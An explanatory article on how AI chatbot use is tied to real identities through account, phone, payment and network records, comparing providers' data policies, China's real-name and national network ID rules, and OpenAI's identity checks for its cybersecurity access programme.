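# Real-name registration and account data in AI services

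## How an AI conversation is tied to a person

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek runs on computers that its provider controls. When a user sends a message, those computers also receive the user's account identity, the time, the network address and the type of device. The provider also keeps the details the user entered at registration, usually an email address or phone number, and payment records for subscribers. All of this information, excluding the conversation itself, is account metadata.

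Real-name registration means that a service establishes each user's legal identity before or during use, even if other people see only a nickname. A real-name rule is a government requirement that services do this. China has such rules for online services. Chatbot providers in most other places have no general duty to register real names, but they often hold enough information to identify a user, or enough for a bank or phone company to do so.

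People disagree about how much identifying information AI providers should hold. Some argue that states should require real names so that someone is accountable for what each account does. Others want providers to check the identity or age of only some users. A third group thinks people should be able to use AI without anyone identifying them. A fourth wants users to prove that they are eligible, because they have paid or are adults, without revealing who they are. Much of the disagreement is about whether a provider can offer anonymous or pseudonymous access without also helping abusers avoid being identified, which depends on how a conversation gets linked to a name.

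### The records and who can put a name to them

The login email is the most common identifier and often a weak one. The chatbot provider has the address, while the mail company also has whatever name the user gave, often a recovery phone number, and the network addresses of past logins. If the user invented the name, identifying them depends on tracing the phone number or network addresses through a phone company or an internet provider. A work address is much easier to trace, because the employer knows whose it is. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may tell an employer that somebody has opened an account with a work address, and the administrators of a business account can read its contents.

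A phone number is a stronger link to a person. The chatbot provider holds the number and has usually confirmed it by texting a code, while the mobile operator holds the subscriber record. In countries with SIM registration laws, the operator or the shop must record an identity document before the card works, so one request to the operator is enough to link the number to a legal name. Elsewhere, the operator may have no name for a prepaid SIM bought with cash, although it still knows roughly where the phone has been. OpenAI also lets users upload their phone's address book and checks which of their contacts use its services. If a friend's entry for the number includes a name, the upload may supply the name that the account holder left out.

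Payment cards lead to a name more reliably than either. The chatbot provider seldom stores the full card number, which a payment company processes, but it typically keeps billing details and a list of transactions. The bank that issued the card knows who holds it, because rules against money laundering require the bank to check the holder's identity. A prepaid gift card can avoid this link to a name. Payment records also tend to last longer than the other links. OpenAI, for example, may keep payment and transaction records for accounting, disputes and regulators after a user has deleted everything else.

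Every request also carries an IP address, the number that tells the network where to send the reply. The chatbot provider logs this address, but only the internet provider it belongs to can look up which customer was using it at a given moment. Many internet providers, especially mobile ones, put a large number of customers behind one public address and need the exact time and the connection's port number to tell them apart. The lookup identifies the subscriber who pays for the line, who may not be the person who typed. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's address with its own, so the logged address leads to the VPN company instead. Some VPN companies advertise that they keep no logs, but Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* warns that a service with a "no-logs" policy may still collect data such as connection timestamps.

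No public register matches device and browser data to a name, but these data are good at linking sessions to each other. A browser reports its version, language and operating system, an app can often read an identifier for the device, and a cookie is a small file that a site leaves behind and reads again on the next visit. When the user logs in during any one of the linked sessions, they can all be tied to a name. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, listed "probabilistic identifiers", meaning a guess from several weak signals that two visits come from the same user or device. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) grouped conversations by author in WildChat, a research collection of chats with OpenAI's models. It treated each combination of a scrambled IP address and two browser headers, one for language and one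 for software version, as a user, which sorted about 172,500 conversations into some 25,400 identities. This method needed no account, but it is imperfect because a person with two devices counts as two people.

An uploaded identity document shows the user's name, face and date of birth, so it identifies them without the need to trace other records. The provider, a verification company working for it, or both may hold the file. Few chatbot users outside countries that require real-name registration have had to supply an identity document.

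### Two directions of search

Suppose a bookkeeper named Joan Petty subscribes to a chatbot. She registered with a free email address and a false name, and confirmed her mobile number. She pays by debit card and mostly writes to the chatbot from home.

An investigator who wants all of Joan Petty's prompts needs an identifier that she and her chatbot account have in common, because asking the chatbot provider for her name will return nothing. Her mobile operator's subscriber record gives her phone number. The provider's account record matches that number to an internal user ID, and the conversation store returns every chat filed under that ID. The investigator could instead use her bank card statement, which shows a monthly charge to the provider. The date, the amount and the last digits of the card identify one entry in the provider's transaction history. Her internet provider's records are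 less precise. They give the IP addresses her house has used, and the chatbot provider's logs then list every account used from those addresses, including her son's.

A single match returns Joan's whole history, including conversations unrelated to the inquiry. If she also used the service without logging in, cookies and device data may add those sessions too.

An investigator can also start with a conversation and work back to the person. Suppose the provider's filter flags a message about poisons at 23:14. The conversation record contains the user ID, and the account record behind that ID contains a false name, an email address, a phone number, billing details and a list of IP addresses with times. The provider may still be unable to identify the user, but the mobile operator and the card issuer can. The internet provider can name the household if it gets the IP address and the time. These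 companies would normally want a legal demand before answering. If their answers agree, the investigator has Joan's name with some confidence, though no record proves that Joan was at the keyboard.

That search depended on the provider having the message in its own system with the user ID attached. A police officer who finds a printed prompt in a drawer has no user ID, so the provider would have to search the text of other people's conversations to find the account, which is a far wider intrusion. Providers also separate some text from its author for internal use. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic described removing the user ID from flagged chats before training safety systems on them, but reserved the right to re-identify those chats to enforce its rules. This kind of separation can be reversed as long as someone keeps the key that links the text to its author.

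Under a real-name rule, Joan's name would lead directly to her account, and the flagged message would lead to her name without any help from the phone company or the bank. Without the rule, an investigator has to ask those companies, which is a nuisance, but someone there might refuse a bad request for Joan's information.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity, unlinkability, confidentiality

Joan's account is pseudonymous, and calling such an account anonymous is the most common mistake in this area. Its handle is not openly tied to her legal identity, but it links all her sessions, so the provider can learn a lot about her, such as that she is a bookkeeper with a teenage son, before it learns her name.

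Anonymous use means that the provider cannot tell which person, among a set of possible users, sent a request. The set matters. Being one of three people who might have written something is poor protection, and being one of a million is not much better if the evidence points at you. Pham, Sheffey and colleagues (2024), in *ProxyGPT*, adopt a standard measure that captures both. If there are *n* suspects and the observer gives suspect *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

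$$\text{degree of anonymity} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 n}$$

The top line is the observer's uncertainty, and the bottom line is the most uncertainty that *n* suspects allow. With a thousand equally likely suspects the result is 1. If the observer is 90 per cent sure of one of them and spreads the rest evenly, it falls to about 0.15, although the crowd is as large as before. (The paper's text describes the two ends of the scale the other way round, but this is how the formula behaves.)

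A further property, unlinkability, means that nobody can tell that two requests came from the same user, or trace a request back to that user's registration or payment. Suppose Joan buys access with cash and receives a random number to log in with. The provider does not know who she is, but it sees every request made under that number. If she once pastes in a letter with her address on it, the provider can link all of those requests to her. If the requests were unlinkable, it could link only the one containing the letter.

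Confidentiality means that the provider cannot read what the user wrote, and it is independent of whether the provider knows who the user is. A service could keep prompts confidential by running its model on sealed hardware and still know who its customers are. An anonymising proxy removes the sender's account metadata before forwarding prompts to an AI provider, but the provider can still read every word. Cryptographic methods can let a model process text that stays unreadable to the provider, but they remain very slow. Pham and colleagues cite one leading system that took eight minutes to produce a single token, roughly a word fragment, from a small model.

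Which property a user needs depends on what they ask. Ken Liu, a Stanford doctoral student who helped build an anonymous chat client, gives two examples in *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, an episode of Brave's podcast. Anonymity helps a user who asks where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, because many people might ask that and it becomes sensitive only once the provider knows who asked. It does little for a user who starts an hour of therapy by sharing their CV, which identifies them whatever the proxy removes. Whether a provider can recognise people from writing without such identifying details is a harder empirical question.

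### Temporary chats and use without an account

Several chatbots offer a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's visible history. ChatGPT's version is Temporary Chat, often called "incognito". Erik Chi, who built the client with Liu, says in the same episode that prompts in this mode stay linked to the account and that OpenAI only stops displaying them. He calls the mode a scam. Liu more mildly describes it as an interface feature that doesn't prove anything about what the company keeps.

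The two of them offer a rival product, so their judgement deserves some caution. They are surely right about the link to the account in the ordinary case, since a logged-in user's request has to carry that user's login. But OpenAI does delete Temporary Chats automatically within 30 days, unless it must keep them for safety or legal reasons, whereas it keeps other chats until the user deletes them. If Joan asks about a medical problem in a Temporary Chat, an investigator who arrives the following week may well find it. One who arrives next year should not, provided that nobody flagged the chat and no court ordered its preservation, though Joan has no way to check this.

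A private browser window discards its cookies when it closes, which removes one way to link sessions. The conversation is still tied to the user's account if they log in, and the provider receives the IP address and browser data even if they don't.

Pham and colleagues surveyed ten popular chatbots in May 2025 and found that seven, including ChatGPT and Gemini, could be used without logging in, though only account holders got the full set of functions. DeepSeek, Claude and Poe always required a login. The logged-out modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not work over Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address by relaying traffic through several volunteers' machines, so visitors had trouble withholding both their email and their IP address. OpenAI also uses cookies to carry logged-out visitors' preferences from one session to the next, which makes those visitors linkable and therefore pseudonymous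 by the definition above.

Three smaller services in the survey required no login: DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, Brave's Leo and AnonChatGPT. Duck.ai and AnonChatGPT pass the prompt to a chatbot through a single intermediary. The model's owner then deals with the intermediary instead of Joan, but the intermediary still receives her IP address unless she hides it. She must now trust the intermediary instead of the model's owner, which may be better for her because the intermediary doesn't have years of her chats filed under her phone number.

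### What providers say they collect and keep

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of providers' own statements. They coded 28 documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly in the versions current in May 2025, for what each company collects, keeps and uses. They found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced that August. They classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but found that all six appear to keep at least some chat data with no time limit, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks.

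King and colleagues had to read six documents for OpenAI alone, because its main policy left out practices described in its help pages. Of the companies they studied, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and account identifiers from chats before training on them. Unlinking a chat from an account does not always hide the user's identity. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta, and the reporters were able to identify at least one user from the material.

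The study was mainly about training, so it covers the text of chats far better than IP logs or phone numbers. For those, readers have to consult the policies themselves, several of which have changed since the study. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) announced a new category, Verification Data, from 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, summarises the other categories in that version. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese provider, sets out its terms in a policy dated 10 February.

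| Provider | Account metadata it says it collects | How long it says it keeps data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Name, contact details, date of birth, payment details, IP address, device identifiers, cookies; identity or age evidence where a user supplies it | Chats and accounts until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; longer for bans, legal duties and financial records |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Identity and contact data, payment details, device and connection data; identity or age evidence in some cases | Chats for five years if the user allows training on them |
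| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Account details, IP address, device identifiers, logs, location; cookies and payment details outside the app | Account data, prompts and payment data for as long as the account exists; longer after a breach of its rules |

King and colleagues report that Anthropic has a 30-day retention period for users who refuse to let their chats be used for training. They report that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to three or 36 months. They also report that Google keeps chats read by human reviewers for three years and stores them apart from the user's account. A user who shortens the setting to three months does not change how long Google keeps a chat that a reviewer has already read.

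Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek specifies how long it keeps IP and device logs. Both say only that they keep data for as long as they need it. This matters for the searches described above because an IP address identifies a household only while the chatbot provider still has its log of addresses and times, and the internet provider still has its list of who held which address. A short retention period at either company would defeat the search, and users cannot tell from these policies whether one exists.

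Identity evidence has the same gap. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's clause, which covers an image of a government document, the number on it, a photo or video of the user and a template of the user's facial geometry. CyberInsider points out that the policy sets no retention period for any of these and does not specify whether Anthropic, its verification company or both store the biometric data. Providers can also collect different data in different countries. ConductAtlas found that the 10 September 2026 version of Anthropic's policy added terms for Korean residents. Under those terms, identity checks use name, birth date, sex, a code for native or foreign status and "duplication information", a value that shows whether the same person has registered before.

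DeepSeek's list resembles its American competitors' in most respects. An earlier version, which BGR quoted in January 2025, asked for an email address, a telephone number or both at sign-up. *DeepSeek*, a University of Alberta privacy assessment, noted that the company also recorded keystroke patterns, which can help distinguish one typist from another. The larger difference is that DeepSeek stores its records in China. Its policy allows it to share them with law enforcement and public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. OpenAI reserves similar powers in its policy, so the main difference for a user in Ohio or Berlin is which legal system applies to the records.

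Privacy policies are also only companies' own descriptions of their practices. In February 2025 security researchers found that code on DeepSeek's web login page connected to computers belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned operator that the United States bars from its market. They discovered this only by deciphering the code, which was obfuscated. It appeared to be part of account creation and login, and according to Fortune (2025) it could have sent some users' login information to the operator. The finding does not show that anyone's data reached China Mobile.

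## The case for state real-name rules

DeepSeek operates under laws that require many online services in China to know who their users are. The Chinese government says it wants to hold people accountable for harmful content, make fraud harder, and protect children. More recently, officials have added that the state can protect personal data by checking identities itself, so that companies collect less. These aims call for different information. Police tracing a fraudster want a legal name, while a service that has to keep out twelve-year-olds only needs to know roughly how old its users are.

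### The government's reasons

The accountability argument starts from the duties that the law puts on providers. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the current text of China's main statute on running online services. Article 49 requires an operator that finds prohibited information from its users to stop it spreading, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. A report about an account with an invented name and a throwaway email address does little to help the police identify the user, and a banned user can open a new account in minutes. If every account is linked to a real person, the police have someone to question, and the provider can refuse to register the same person again.

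How much this is worth depends on what people have to answer for. Article 13 of the law covers pornography and invasions of privacy, but it also forbids inciting subversion of state power and endangering the nation's "security, reputation, or interests". The rules for AI apply before anyone publishes anything. Article 6 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), known in English as the Deep Synthesis Provisions, forbids using a generative service even to produce prohibited information. Real-name records would therefore help the police find both a man cloning voices for a scam and a woman who asked a chatbot to draft a leaflet against the Party. Anyone who wants the records used only against the scammer has to rely on the courts and the police to make that distinction.

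Article 7 of the Provisions lists user registration and anti-fraud measures among the systems that a provider must set up. It makes sense to connect the two, because the Provisions cover tools that imitate faces and voices, and having to register a traceable phone number makes it riskier to use them for fraud. However, the Provisions contain no figures showing that registration deters fraud.

Another argument is that a state-run ID would protect personal data. In *关于起草《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明*, China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, wrote that its proposed national network ID would reduce the personal data that platforms over-collect and store while citing the real-name system as their reason. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2025), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, begins its explanation of the ID with someone who registers under their real name and then gets sales calls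 from strangers who know it. Both accounts amount to an admission that real-name registration had spread people's data. The government's remedy was to change who holds the data while keeping the registration.

### Which rules apply to chatbots

The basic identity duty is in Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law. Older guides cite it as Article 24, its number until amendments came into force on 1 January 2026 (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026).

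Article 26 covers internet and phone providers, domain name registrars, and companies that provide "services such as information publication or instant messaging". They must require each new user to provide "true identity information" and refuse service to anyone who does not. Under Article 64, a regulator first orders an offending company to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator fines it RMB 50,000 to 500,000 (about $7,400 to $74,000). The regulator may also close the website or app or revoke the company's licence, and the managers responsible face fines of up to RMB 100,000.

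The article does not mention chatbots, though the words "such as" leave room for a regulator to include them. A provider could reasonably argue from the statute alone that it need not identify a user who only chats in private, because that user is not publishing anything and the chatbot is not another person on a messaging service.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions close most of that gap. They took effect on 10 January 2023, and Article 23 defines the technology they cover to include question-and-answer dialogue. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities in accordance with the law, which they may do through a mobile number, an identity-card number, an organisation's registration code or the national network identity service. It also forbids them to provide "information publishing services" to anyone who has not been verified. That ban would not stop an unverified user from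 chatting in private, but the duty to verify is not limited to publishing, so the natural reading is that a chatbot provider has to verify its users.

A phone number is enough for this because Article 26 also applies to mobile operators, so the chatbot provider may never hold the user's legal name. Joan Petty could have registered with a prepaid SIM not linked to her name, but a user in China who follows the rules cannot.

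Secondary sources disagree on whether the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, contain an identity rule. Article 9 of the April 2023 draft required providers to obtain "real identity information" from users in accordance with the Cybersecurity Law, according to Stanford's DigiChina translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Article 9 of the final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), requires only a service agreement with users who register. The Library of Congress (2023) confirms that the drafters deleted the identity wording.

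Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, concluded from the deletion that people could now "technically" use these services anonymously. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, also noted the deletion but warned that providers might still have to verify identities under the Cybersecurity Law. The law firm's reading is more convincing, because the deleted clause only referred back to the Cybersecurity Law, which did not change, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions had already been in force for seven months. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law-firm briefing, likewise places identity verification under the Deep Synthesis rules and mentions no such duty under the 2023 Measures. The duty comes from Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law and, more clearly for chatbots, Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions,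 rather than from the final Measures themselves.

The deletion may still matter in marginal cases. Article 11 of the final Measures forbids providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that can identify a user. A provider that let visitors ask a few questions without registering could cite this in its defence, though it would still have to explain why the Deep Synthesis Provisions did not apply. The Measures also do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, such as a university running a model for its own researchers. Under Article 20, if a foreign service reaches the Chinese public without following the rules, the Cyberspace Administration notifies other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it.

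### Logs and labels

A verified identity shows who holds an account, but investigators need the provider's records to find out what that person did with it. Several rules make providers keep those records. Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, requires operators to retain network logs for at least six months. If DeepSeek's IP and device logs count as network logs, the law sets a minimum retention period for them, which the company's privacy policy does not.

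The six-month rule concerns logs of how a network runs and of security incidents, and does not clearly cover the text of prompts. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions addresses that text more directly, requiring providers to review what users enter and what the system generates, using software or people, and to keep network logs. When providers find illegal or harmful information, they must save the relevant records, report it to the authorities and take action against the user, up to closing the account. Article 14 of the 2023 Measures also requires providers to keep records and report when they discover someone using their service for illegal activities. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies investigating crimes or protecting national security.

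Providers must also label what their systems generate, a duty introduced by the Deep Synthesis Provisions in January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, set out more detailed rules for visible or audible labels on several types of content and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. Under Article 5, the hidden label includes the fact that the content is synthetic, the provider's name or code and a number for the piece of content. The article also refers in open-ended terms to other information about how the content was produced, but it does not list the user's name, phone number or account.

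The content number could still lead to the user. Suppose the police find a forged photograph in a group chat. They read the provider's code and the content number from the file and ask the provider which account generated it. If the provider has kept a record linking content numbers to accounts, it can find the account and its phone number, which leads to a name. The Measures do not expressly require such a record, although Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to keep log data on generated content. This method fails for screenshots and for text that a user copies out of a chat window, because neither carries the original file's metadata.

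Article 6 extends the trail to the platforms where people share generated content. These platforms must check files for hidden labels and warn viewers about synthetic content. They must also add their own name or code and another content number to the metadata, which can then show both which service made a file and where someone posted it.

In one situation the labelling rules do make providers log the user. A customer making an advertisement may want an image without a visible label. Article 9 allows the provider to supply one if the user agreement sets out the customer's own labelling duties and responsibilities. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information that most likely identifies who received the content. (The English version speaks of "provided objects", which appears to be a literal translation of a Chinese term for recipients.)

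### What companion services must collect

China's newest identity rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. They exclude customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as these do not involve continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot that some people use for office work and others treat as a confidant could be either covered or excluded.

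City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, includes the full text of Article 12. The article requires providers to have users register in accordance with the law and their agreement. Users must also supply necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026), an entry in a database of technology rules, classes this as a "user identification requirement". That label slightly overstates Article 12, which does not itself require a real name, though registering "in accordance with the law" brings in the older identity rules where they apply. The emergency contact is new, and it gives the provider information about a second person who may never have used the service.

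Providers collect this information because Article 13 requires them to intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact when they find that a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a major financial loss. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18, requires a guardian's consent for other companion services for children under 14, and requires providers to take effective measures to identify minors. Article 30 sets fines of RMB 100,000 to 200,000 for violations that endanger someone's life or health and result in harm.

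This is probably the most sympathetic argument for registration in any of the Chinese rules. A companion app with anonymous users can comfort them, but it cannot call their families. But the duty does not require a legal name, since a provider with the right phone number could call a user's sister while knowing the user only by a nickname. Registration also carries a risk here, because people often tell a companion what they are hiding from their families. If a gay teenager has listed a hostile father as his guardian, the call meant to protect him may make his situation worse.

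Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history, and prohibits providers from passing users' interaction data to third parties without clear consent. The article makes an exception where the law provides otherwise, so it does not protect a conversation from a lawful police request.

### How the national network ID works

The second paragraph of Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to a "trusted online identity strategy", whose main product is the national network ID. The Deep Synthesis Provisions listed the ID in 2022 as a way to verify AI users, but the rules governing it, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), did not take effect until 15 July 2025. China's Ministry of Public Security issued those rules with the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies.

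Suppose a man named Zhou Ping wants to use the ID to register with a chatbot.

1. Zhou applies to a national platform through an official app. He needs a valid identity document, such as a resident identity card. A parent or guardian would have to apply for a child under 14 and supervise an applicant aged 14 to 17.
2. The national platform issues him a network number and a network certificate. The number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to his identity but contains no readable personal information. The certificate is a digital credential that carries the number and his identity details in unreadable form.
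3. Zhou chooses the network ID when the chatbot asks him to verify himself. This works only if the chatbot provider has joined the system.
4. The national platform checks the credential and returns the result to the chatbot provider.
5. The provider opens the account. Under Article 7 it may not then ask Zhou for his identity details in readable form, unless another law requires it or he agrees.

Zhejiang Fazhi Bao compares the system to a state-run warehouse of identity information, where the network number is the number on a storage-room door and the certificate is the access card. A user gives the service the door number, and the warehouse checks the card.

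By default, the chatbot provider receives only the result of the check. If the law requires the provider to keep details from Zhou's identity document, Article 8 lets the national platform supply the minimum necessary with his authorisation or separate consent. For children and older people, the platform may also supply an age marker. The provider still gets Zhou's IP address, device data and every prompt he writes, so his use is pseudonymous at best. The Measures do not require a different network number for each service. If Zhou's number is the same everywhere, two companies could compare records and recognise him as one person without knowing his name.

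The Ministry of Public Security runs the national platform, so it can connect the number to Zhou's legal identity. The platform also processes each check and would normally be able to identify the service that requested it. It is unclear whether the platform keeps a record of these checks, because the Measures do not address this. Article 9 limits the platform to the information necessary for authentication and forbids it to use the data for other purposes without separate consent, again with an exception where laws or regulations provide otherwise. Article 11 allows the platform not to inform users when the law requires secrecy. Nothing in the Measures provides for sending Zhou's conversations to the ministry, so police who wanted them would have to get them from the chatbot provider.

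"Voluntary" refers to the choice of method. Where another law requires identification, Zhou can decline the network ID, but he must then verify himself by phone number, identity card or another lawful means. During the consultation, a ministry researcher described the ID as an alternative to existing methods, according to Caixin Global's *New Digital ID System is Optional, Not Mandatory, Ministry Researcher says* (2024). The final text gives this assurance some legal force by requiring government departments and major industries to keep other methods available, and online platforms to offer equal service to people who use them. Article 14 lists penalties for platforms that break the equal-service rule, but government departments and major industries that drop the alternatives are covered only by a general clause on neglect of duty and abuse of power.

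The ministry received more than 17,000 comments on the draft, according to Huang's (2025) Caixin report, *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification*. According to an AI-written summary attached to the article, experts feared the ID could become compulsory in practice if enough industries adopted it, and some users had already encountered cases where they could not avoid the app. The summary gives the wrong year for when the rules took effect, so its other details need some caution. The worry is still reasonable, because a service can offer an alternative that satisfies the rule on paper but make it so slow that most people give up.

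### Less data for companies, more for the police?

Officials are right that the ID can reduce the data companies hold. A chatbot provider that receives only a "yes" from the national platform has no identity-card number to leak or sell. Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that platforms would collect fewer names, document numbers and faces. The benefit is limited to people who choose the ID and services that accept it. It is also smaller for chatbots that have only asked for a phone number, since these may never have held identity documents.

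In February 2025, Chinese Human Rights Defenders, a network of activists, and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, warned in *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* that the draft would further restrict expression and access to information, hinder the work of human rights defenders and violate international standards. The final version is clearer that use is voluntary, but it leaves the ministry in charge of the platform, and this is the feature that most directly centralises control.

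The strength of that concern depends on how much the network ID adds to what the ministry could already learn. The police issue Zhou's identity card, so the ministry can already find out who he is, and it could already ask a chatbot provider for his account. But an investigator has to know or guess which services he uses and then approach each of them. If the national platform keeps a log of its checks, one query could produce a list of every service where Zhou has used the ID. For a journalist or an activist, that list might be sensitive even if nobody reads the prompts. The ministry could have reduced the data that companies hold without being able to compile such a list, by issuing a credential that services check without contacting the ministry each time.

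A single ID could also let the state cut someone off from many services at once. The Measures have no article on suspending or revoking a network number, so they set no grounds for either and no appeal procedure. The danger depends mostly on whether the ID stays voluntary in practice. Under the present rules, Zhou could lose his number and still register with his phone or identity card. If those alternatives disappeared or became too troublesome to use, a revocation could shut him out of every service that requires identification.

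NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), a draft cybercrime law from January, would give the police a larger role by making the Ministry of Public Security the lead agency for preventing online crime. It would also extend liability to foreign organisations that serve users in China, if they break the law and harm Chinese interests. Its stated principles include putting prevention first and tackling crime at its source. Real-name registration fits that approach well, since it collects evidence about every user before anyone has done anything wrong.

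### Identity duties outside China

ARTICLE 19's *China* (2025) warned that the network ID could add to increasingly repressive norms of internet governance in other countries. A comparable rule elsewhere would have to make AI providers identify ordinary adults who use an ordinary chatbot. South Korea's real-name rule, since repealed, applied to people posting on large websites. Age-check laws in other countries are also narrower, because a service can comply by finding out whether a user is old enough. Anthropic's terms for Korean residents provide for checks of name and birth date, but one company's terms do not establish that Korean law requires every AI provider to identify every user. None of these is a confirmed example of a general identity duty for AI users outside China, but such a duty may exist elsewhere.

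## The case for providers checking some users' identity or age

Outside China, most chatbot providers ask for an identity document or proof of age only in particular circumstances. Supporters of this approach think a check is justified when a user wants a capability that could do serious damage, when an account already looks suspicious, or when a service is meant only for adults. They see no reason to require one for ordinary uses, such as a bookkeeper getting help with a spreadsheet.

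Anthropic states the principle more broadly in *Identity verification on Claude*: "Being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using ..." The company says it is introducing checks for only "a few use cases", though the principle, taken literally, would justify checking everyone.

The best argument for checks concerns requests that have both good and bad uses. A security consultant testing a client's server and a criminal breaking into it may type the same words, so the model cannot tell them apart from the prompt. A provider that knows nothing about them has to help both or refuse both. If it can find out who they are and what they are authorised to do, it can help the consultant and refuse the criminal. OpenAI reasons this way about the models it offers with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity work. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak'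 security project and reveals new cyber model*, the company accepted that these models carry extra risks but argued that defenders need them. It said its controls include identity verification, monitoring and limits on approved use.

### Checks for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI started with developers, who use its models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests. In April 2025, the company announced that organisations would need to verify themselves to use some future models (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use while still offering advanced models to everyone else (quoted in Biometric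 Update, 2025, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*). The 90-day limit presumably made it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name with the same ID.

The rules have since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several may get them blocked. OpenAI may also check a business's legal name, address and registration number against official records. Applicants who fail keep their existing access, but OpenAI will not override the result or explain it.

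Some developers doubted the official reason. *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, argued that the company really wanted to prevent distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. OpenAI had said that DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. The post offers no direct evidence that this was the motive, but the suspicion is plausible. Preventing distillation mainly protects OpenAI's business, which is a weaker reason to collect a developer's passport than stopping an attack on a hospital.

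The safety argument is clearer in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, which asks for identification in exchange for fewer refusals. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for approved organisations that develop working exploits or carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system. People outside the programme, such as a programmer who wants a code review, can still use OpenAI's general models with the standard safeguards.

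Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with an eligible paid plan, and they must secure their accounts before starting the identity check. Persona, a San Francisco company that verifies identities for other businesses, carries out the check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check involves a government ID, "know-your-customer" checks like those banks run, and other signals such as the condition of the user's device.

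The account must also have a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a small physical device that the user plugs in or taps to log in. The identity check connects a person to an account, and the passkey makes it much harder for anyone else to take over that account by stealing a password. OpenAI also turns off password logins and ordinary email recovery. These measures partly answer the forum post's objection that an attacker could get around verification by using a stolen account, but they don't help if the verified person willingly hands over the device.

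OpenAI first set 1 September 2026 as the date for its passkey requirement, and Yubico (2026), which makes hardware security keys, announced that the requirement had taken effect that day. But OpenAI's help pages gave existing individual users until 1 October to comply.

Passing the identity check does not guarantee access, because OpenAI also considers what applicants intend to do and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another post on the company's forum, a user described passing Persona's check and still being refused. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI now tells applicants that they can try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still cannot reverse a refusal. The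 company has also apologised for a fault in its verification process, after which it removed some Blue users' access and asked them to apply again, although they had already given up their anonymity to get it.

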